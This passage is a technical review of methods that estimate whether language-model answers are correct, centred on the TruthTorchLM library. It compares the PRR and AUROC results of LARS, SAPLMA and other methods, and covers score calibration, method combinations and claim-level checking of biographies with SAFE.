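Yaldiz and colleagues say LARS and SAPLMA can be expected to lead, since both learn from labelled data. They don't specify the data in the library paper. In the companion study, Bakman and colleagues trained LARS on 18,000 questions: 8,000 from TriviaQA, 5,000 from GSM8K and 5,000 from NaturalQA, a set of questions people typed into Google. They trained SAPLMA on only the 13,000 questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, because SAPLMA did better without NaturalQA.

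The library's results very probably come from the same trained models as an earlier companion study by Bakman and colleagues. They report that the best single method had a PRR of 0.78 and 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.72 and 0.69 on GSM8K, with LLaMA first in each pair. In the library paper, LARS has 0.783 and 0.766 on TriviaQA and 0.719 and 0.686 on GSM8K, which round to the same values. The best unsupervised scores in the two papers also match to two decimals, excluding MultiLLMCollab, which the earlier study didn't test.

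LARS and SAPLMA were therefore trained on thousands of questions from the two datasets used to rank them, while the other methods had no such training. The comparison is fair provided the test questions were new to them, and users with labelled data for their own task might get a similar advantage. But the table doesn't measure how well the two methods work on unfamiliar kinds of questions. In the group's own test on biographies, which neither method was trained on, both lost their lead.

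Outside evidence also gives reason for caution about SAPLMA, which scored lower when its training data differed from the test data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports SAPLMA's PRR averaged over three question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and activations from the last token, PRR was 0.61 when the training and test data came from the same source, 0.21 when the training data left out the test dataset, and −0.06 when the training data came from a different kind of task. With OLMo-2-7B, PRR fell less, from 0.53 to 0.40 and 0.28 in the same two cases.

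A user without labelled data close to the intended use would be safer starting with the unsupervised methods than relying on a ready-trained LARS or SAPLMA.

### Does the ranking hold on newer models?

LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024. Studies from 2026 tested many of the same methods on newer models, and the methods ranked differently.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The next table compares some of its TriviaQA results, for models that answered without written reasoning, with the library's results for LLaMA-3-8B. All figures are AUROC.

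| Method | LLaMA-3-8B (*TruthTorchLM*) | Qwen3-1.7B (Ou and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B (Ou and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B (Ou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.366 | 0.338 | 0.257 |
| SemanticEntropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 |
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.717 | 0.824 | 0.626 |
| VerbalizedConfidence | 0.759 | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 |
| PTrue | 0.727 | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 |

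PTrue ranks last of the five methods on LLaMA-3-8B and first on Qwen3-4B, and it performs close to chance on Llama-3.2-1B. Ou and colleagues found that methods that ask a model to assess its own answer work better on larger models within a family, and better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2. The library's results fit this pattern, since PTrue and VerbalizedConfidence do better with GPT-4o-mini than with LLaMA on both datasets.

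The Eccentricity results are odd. An AUROC of 0.257 still carries information, because reversing the scores would raise it to 0.743. The cause is more likely a difference in implementation, such as the sign of the score, than the method failing on all three models. Across all their metrics, Ou and colleagues rank the degree-matrix and eigenvalue-sum methods first, but neither is in the library paper's results table.

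The GSM8K results are less informative. Without writing out their steps, these small models solved few of the problems, so there were few correct answers to rank. Most methods scored near or below chance on Qwen3-4B, often with margins of three or four points.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 text-only methods on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two Qwen3 models. It used 500 questions from each of four datasets, including TriviaQA, and had the models reason before answering. No method was best in every setting, but methods that combine several signals, such as agreement among answers and the model's stated confidence, did well in most.

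Sampling several answers takes much more computation with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 17 tasks. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence in a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.687. Agreement between two answers scored 0.633, and agreement among eight scored 0.707. Averaging agreement and stated confidence gave 0.777 with only two answers.

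In the library's GSM8K results, by contrast, VerbalizedConfidence does much worse than most agreement-based methods. For a reasoning model, Del and colleagues make a good case for trying stated confidence first and adding a second answer if the budget allows. But on competition maths problems and law questions, agreement between two answers did better than the confidence stated in those same answers.

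These newer studies provide little evidence about LARS and SAPLMA. Wang and Zhang limited their tests to text-only methods, Del and colleagues tested only stated confidence and agreement, and the Qwen3 results on TriviaQA from Ou and colleagues include neither LARS nor SAPLMA. It is still unknown whether the two methods would keep their lead on newer models, even after retraining.

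## Calibrating scores, combining methods and checking long texts

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of a method's scores. To decide whether an application should show a given answer, its developer also needs to know what a particular score means.

### Putting scores on one scale

Suppose Confidence gives an answer a score of −0.105 and VerbalizedConfidence gives it 70. The first score is a mean log-probability and the second is a rating out of 100. Neither shows how often answers with that score are right, so the two can't be compared.

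The library's `calibrate_truth_method` function converts such values to a common scale. The user attaches a normaliser (a conversion rule) to each truth method and passes in a dataset, a model and a correctness evaluator. The example on *TruthTorchLM*'s PyPI page uses 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model answers them, the truth methods score the answers, and the function fits each normaliser to the results.

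Min-max scaling is the simplest rule:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

This scaling needs no correctness labels, but the scaled score gives little information about whether an answer is correct. According to the documentation of LM-Polygraph, which offers the same rule, the scaled score has no direct connection to output quality. A scaled score of 0.9 means only that the raw score was near the top of the observed range, and a single extreme score can push all the others into a narrow range.

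Isotonic regression uses the labels. It looks for the values that come closest to the labels without ever falling as the raw score rises. The procedure sorts the answers by score and starts with their labels, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value falls. Here is an example with six answers:

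| Raw score | Label | Min-max | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| −1.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| −0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Min-max scaling gives the incorrect answer at −0.4 a high score, 0.85. Isotonic regression gives it 0.5, because one of the two answers in that range is wrong. Neither method reverses the order of any two answers, but isotonic regression creates ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the ties raise AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94, but only because the example fits and tests the regression on the same answers. LM-Polygraph's *Core Normalization Configuration* recommends an isotonic method when the order of the scores matters. Six answers are far too few to justify scores of 0 and 1, which is why the library's example uses 1,000.

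### Cut-offs that fail on new questions

Bakman and colleagues tested whether a cut-off chosen on one set of questions still works on another. For each of 19 methods, they chose cut-offs on 500 questions, tested them on 1,000 others, and averaged the results of five runs.

They measured recall, which here means the share of wrong answers that a cut-off catches. If a developer picks a cut-off that catches 80% of the wrong answers in the first set and it catches only 65% in the second, the error is 0.15. The average recall error (ARE) is the mean of these errors over N targets, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

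ARE = (1/N) × Σ |target recall − actual recall|

The table gives the ARE of seven methods on TriviaQA, with cut-offs chosen on TriviaQA itself or on the maths problems of GSM8K.

| Method | LLaMA, cut-off from TriviaQA | LLaMA, cut-off from GSM8K | GPT, cut-off from TriviaQA | GPT, cut-off from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| SemanticEntropy | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
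| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.289 |
| PTrue | 0.035 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.200 |
| VerbalizedConfidence | 0.172 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| Inside | 0.040 | 0.295 | – | – |

With samples of this size, chance alone gives an ARE of about 0.04 if a model gets a fifth of the questions wrong, so differences among the lowest figures mean little.

The result for LARS is more worrying. LARS ranks answers well on both datasets, and its training data included both. Yet on GPT-4o-mini, a cut-off set on maths problems misses its target on trivia by 29 percentage points on average. In the opposite direction, the ARE is 0.395. A method can therefore have a high AUROC on two tasks and still need a different cut-off for each.

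MARS, SemanticEntropy and Eccentricity stay below 0.10 in every test. Bakman and colleagues write that all the other methods exceed 0.10 at least once, but in their tables the highest value for the confidence version of Eccentricity is 0.098.

The same study found that prompts urging a model to be confident weaken many scores, but methods based on agreement among answers are less affected. Typos and earlier chat messages had little effect on most methods.

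Isotonic regression can have the same problem as a cut-off, since it also learns from the calibration questions. Someone building a legal assistant would do better to collect and label a few hundred questions from lawyers than to copy the library's TriviaQA example.

### What calibration can't repair

Even with ideal calibration data, a score may contain too little information to be useful. Srey and colleagues prove a limit on how well such a score can rank answers:

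|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

Here p is the share of answers that are correct, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If half the answers are correct and I is 0.005 (in natural-log units), AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

The proof first bounds how far AUROC can be from 0.5 by the difference between the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that this difference must be small when the mutual information is small.

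The limit works in one direction only, because a highly informative score can still rank answers badly. This happens, for instance, if very high and very low scores both go with correct answers and middling scores go with incorrect ones.

Srey and colleagues show that entropy can fail in this way with an extreme case. Their hypothetical model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer at one token, and every other token is fixed. The entropy is the same whichever answer the model gives, so it can't be used to tell whether the answer is right.

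They also propose Truth AnChoring (TAC), a learned form of calibration that trains a small neural network on labelled answers to turn a single score into the probability that an answer is correct. They judge the result mainly by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers into ten bins by predicted probability and average the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its actual share of correct answers, giving larger bins more weight.

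With Ministral-3-8B, TAC lowered the average ECE of ten scoring methods from 27.1 to 9.6 percentage points on TriviaQA. The average fell from 33.1 to 6.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 35.3 to 13.8 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. These improvements are large, but the raw scores were easy to improve on because many of them aren't designed as probabilities. Srey and colleagues don't compare TAC with isotonic regression, so it is unclear whether TruthTorchLM users would gain by switching to TAC.

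TAC raised average AUROC by about 3 to 5 points on the same three datasets. It can do this because, unlike isotonic regression, it can reverse the order of the scores. The largest gain was with Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, where the AUROC of one method rose from 0.175 to 0.822. Reversing the raw scores alone would have given 0.825.

TAC needs few labels to reduce calibration error. With eight labelled answers, it lowered the average ECE on TriviaQA by 12 points, though it also lowered AUROC by 7 points. Like the cut-offs, it does worse on questions from a different dataset than the one used for training. Training on TriviaQA left an ECE of 26.0 on PopQA, about twice the ECE from training on PopQA itself.

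### Combining several methods

A second score can add information that the first lacks. Bakman and colleagues combined all their methods, using 100 labelled questions to put the scores on a common scale and fit the combinations. The table gives the PRR of several combinations. For the "standardised" scores, they subtracted the mean and then divided by the standard deviation.

| Combination | TriviaQA, LLaMA | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, LLaMA | GSM8K, GPT |
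|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Maximum of raw scores | 0.09 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Mean of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Mean of isotonic scores | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Linear model on raw scores | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Linear model on isotonic scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
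| Decision tree on isotonic scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The maximum of the raw scores shows why a common scale matters. Its PRR with LLaMA is 0.09 on TriviaQA and −0.02 on GSM8K, the same to two decimals as AttentionScore alone in the library's benchmark. AttentionScore adds up logarithms over a whole text and can produce very large numbers, so its score was probably the highest for nearly every answer, leaving the better methods with little effect on the result.

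A linear model on isotonic scores matches the best single method or beats it by up to 0.04 in all four columns. On raw scores, it also reaches 0.82 on TriviaQA with LLaMA, because it can learn a weight that suits each method's scale. But it does worse than the best single method in both GPT columns. Plain averages do very well on TriviaQA but poorly on GSM8K, because many of the methods being averaged are weak there.

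Users without trained methods may gain more from averaging scores. When Bakman and colleagues left out LARS and SAPLMA, the mean of the isotonic scores had a PRR of 0.75 on TriviaQA with LLaMA, compared with 0.68 for the best remaining method. On GSM8K, the PRRs were 0.60 and 0.59.

Running all 19 methods on every answer would be too expensive for most applications. Bakman and colleagues tested only the full set, out of 524,268 possible combinations of two or more methods. Srey and colleagues found that pairs of scores often ranked answers better than single scores, especially when the two scores drew on different kinds of information, such as internal activations and stated confidence. It would be sensible to start with such a pair.

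### From a biography to scored claims

A reader couldn't tell from one score for a whole biography which of its facts to doubt. Longer texts also tend to have a higher share of errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found support for 94.5% of the facts in GPT-4o biographies of about 100 words, and for 90.5% in those of about 500.

The library therefore scores each factual claim separately, using what its developers call claim check methods. Some of these evaluate a claim directly, while three wrap the ordinary truth methods so that they can work on claims. The biography of Andrew Shue, the actor whom LLaMA-3-8B wrongly placed in *The Breakfast Club*, can show how one of the wrappers, `QuestionAnswerGeneration`, works:

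1. A language model splits the biography into claims. Its instructions are to make each one understandable by itself, with full names in place of pronouns. The Shue biography yields 24 claims: 12 about his birth and careers, six about his film and television roles, and six about his business ventures and family. One of the six about roles is that he played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*.
2. A model writes a question to which the claim would be an answer, such as "Who played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*?"
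3. The model under test answers the question without seeing the biography.
4. An entailment model checks whether the new answer agrees with the claim. If the answer is "Emilio Estevez", it doesn't, and the claim gets the lowest possible score.
5. If the answer agrees with the claim, the chosen truth methods score it as they would any short answer. With several questions per claim, the method can average the scores.

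The first two steps can introduce mistakes. The biography describes Clark as a popular student, but none of the 24 claims mentions this, so it is never checked. The biography's false statement that Shue starred in the film *Mallrats* with two other actors is split into three claims, so one mistake is counted three times.

The wording of the question matters too. "What role did Andrew Shue play in *The Breakfast Club*?" falsely assumes that he was in the film, and a model could easily accept that. One of the worked examples in the group's prompt turns a claim about the Great Depression into a yes-or-no question, which reveals the expected answer.

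Bakman and colleagues compared this procedure with two simpler ones:

| Strategy | Question given to the truth method | Answer given to the truth method |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Original request for a biography | The claim |
| Question generation | New question about the claim | The claim |
| Question-answer generation | New question about the claim | The model's new answer |

Question-answer generation generally worked best and the naive strategy worst. With the naive strategy, the model may give a low probability to a true claim from the Shue biography, such as "Amy Robach is a journalist", because it would be a very odd reply to a request for his life story. Generating new answers also gives the truth method text that the model produced in reply to the question, as most of these methods assume.

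Asking five questions per claim nearly always worked better than asking one, and averaging the five scores worked better than taking the highest or lowest. But this takes a lot of computation. The Shue biography would need about 840 short generations with five questions for each of its 24 claims and a truth method that samples five more answers per question.

`AnswerClaimEntailment`, a method designed for claims, needs no truth method. In the library's example, it uses three questions per claim, generates two answers to each, and compares the answers with the claim using an entailment model. That comes to about 216 generations for the same biography.

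### How SAFE labels the claims

Testing these scores requires knowing which claims are true, but a generated biography has no reference answers. So the library uses SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 method that checks claims with Google.

SAFE has a language model rewrite each claim to stand alone, check its relevance to the question, and write search queries. By default, it runs five searches per claim and reads the top three results of each. The model then labels the claim supported or unsupported. Claims that fail the relevance check get the label "irrelevant". Bakman and colleagues treat supported claims as correct and unsupported ones as incorrect.

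Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies and found that it agreed with the majority verdict of three people on 84.5% of them. SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography, so labelling 50 biographies one after another would take about a day and cost about $25. Their own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single search only if that fails, agreed with the human verdicts on 89.3% and was faster and cheaper. These results deserve some caution because Zhao and colleagues were comparing SAFE with a method they had developed.

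In both of the SAFE errors they describe in detail, SAFE rejected a true claim. It found no support for the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, because it had only short search extracts and not his Wikipedia page. It also rejected the claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. The search results repeatedly mentioned "50 nominations", a total across all awards, which SAFE mistook for the Academy Award total.

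VeriScore, a similar tool that also labels claims by web search, has the same weakness. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and two of them judged 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. When its search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore gives that claim the same label as a false one.

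Errors on this scale could make a truth method look much worse than it is. If SAFE had VeriScore's error rates and its errors were unrelated to the truth values, a true AUROC of 0.82 would be measured as 0.70. But the errors may well be related to the truth values. Obscure facts are harder to find on the web and also harder for a model to recall, so SAFE could wrongly mark obscure but true claims as unsupported while a truth method gives them low scores. Those low scores would count as correct, which would raise the measured AUROC.

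### Results on biographies

*TruthTorchLM* reports results for 50 biographies from FactScore-Bio, a set of requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. They contain 1,764 claims for LLaMA-3-8B and 1,290 for GPT-4o-mini. Bakman and colleagues' study has the same numbers, so the texts are probably the same. The paper doesn't specify which claim check method produced the scores. The table includes 10 of the 15 methods tested.

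| Method | AUROC, LLaMA | AUROC, GPT | PRR, LLaMA | PRR, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbalizedConfidence | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.460 | 0.514 |
| Eccentricity | 0.695 | 0.671 | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| SelfDetection | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| CrossExamination | 0.683 | 0.635 | 0.361 | 0.289 |
| SemanticEntropy | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.403 | 0.447 |
| LARS | 0.677 | 0.640 | 0.391 | 0.294 |
| SAR | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.389 | 0.433 |
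| MARS | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.367 | 0.405 |
| SAPLMA | 0.651 | – | 0.347 | – |
| Inside | 0.636 | – | 0.221 | – |

Most methods do much worse on biographical claims than on TriviaQA, and their scores are closer together. With LLaMA, all 15 have an AUROC between 0.636 and 0.698. LARS, which scores highest on TriviaQA with both models, comes eighth of 15 with LLaMA and 11th of 12 with GPT-4o-mini. It may have learned patterns from its training questions that don't apply to biographical claims.

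VerbalizedConfidence performs best on both metrics with both models. With LLaMA, its AUROC lead over Eccentricity is only 0.003, which is far too small to be meaningful. Each AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.025 even if all 1,764 claims were independent, and claims from the same biography are not. With GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC lead of 0.036 over SemanticEntropy is more convincing.

GoogleSearchCheck has no result on this dataset. A test would have favoured it, since SAFE also gets its labels from Google.

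The companion study also tried 50 questions from LongFact-Objects, which covers 38 topics including chemistry, gaming and geography. PRR was lower on these questions than on the biographies, so the figures above may overstate performance in general use.

VerbalizedConfidence also takes little compute, but its cut-offs are unreliable. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, it had the highest ARE of all 19 methods (0.172), even when calibrated on questions from the same dataset. It is better suited to choosing which claims a person should check first than to deleting claims automatically.
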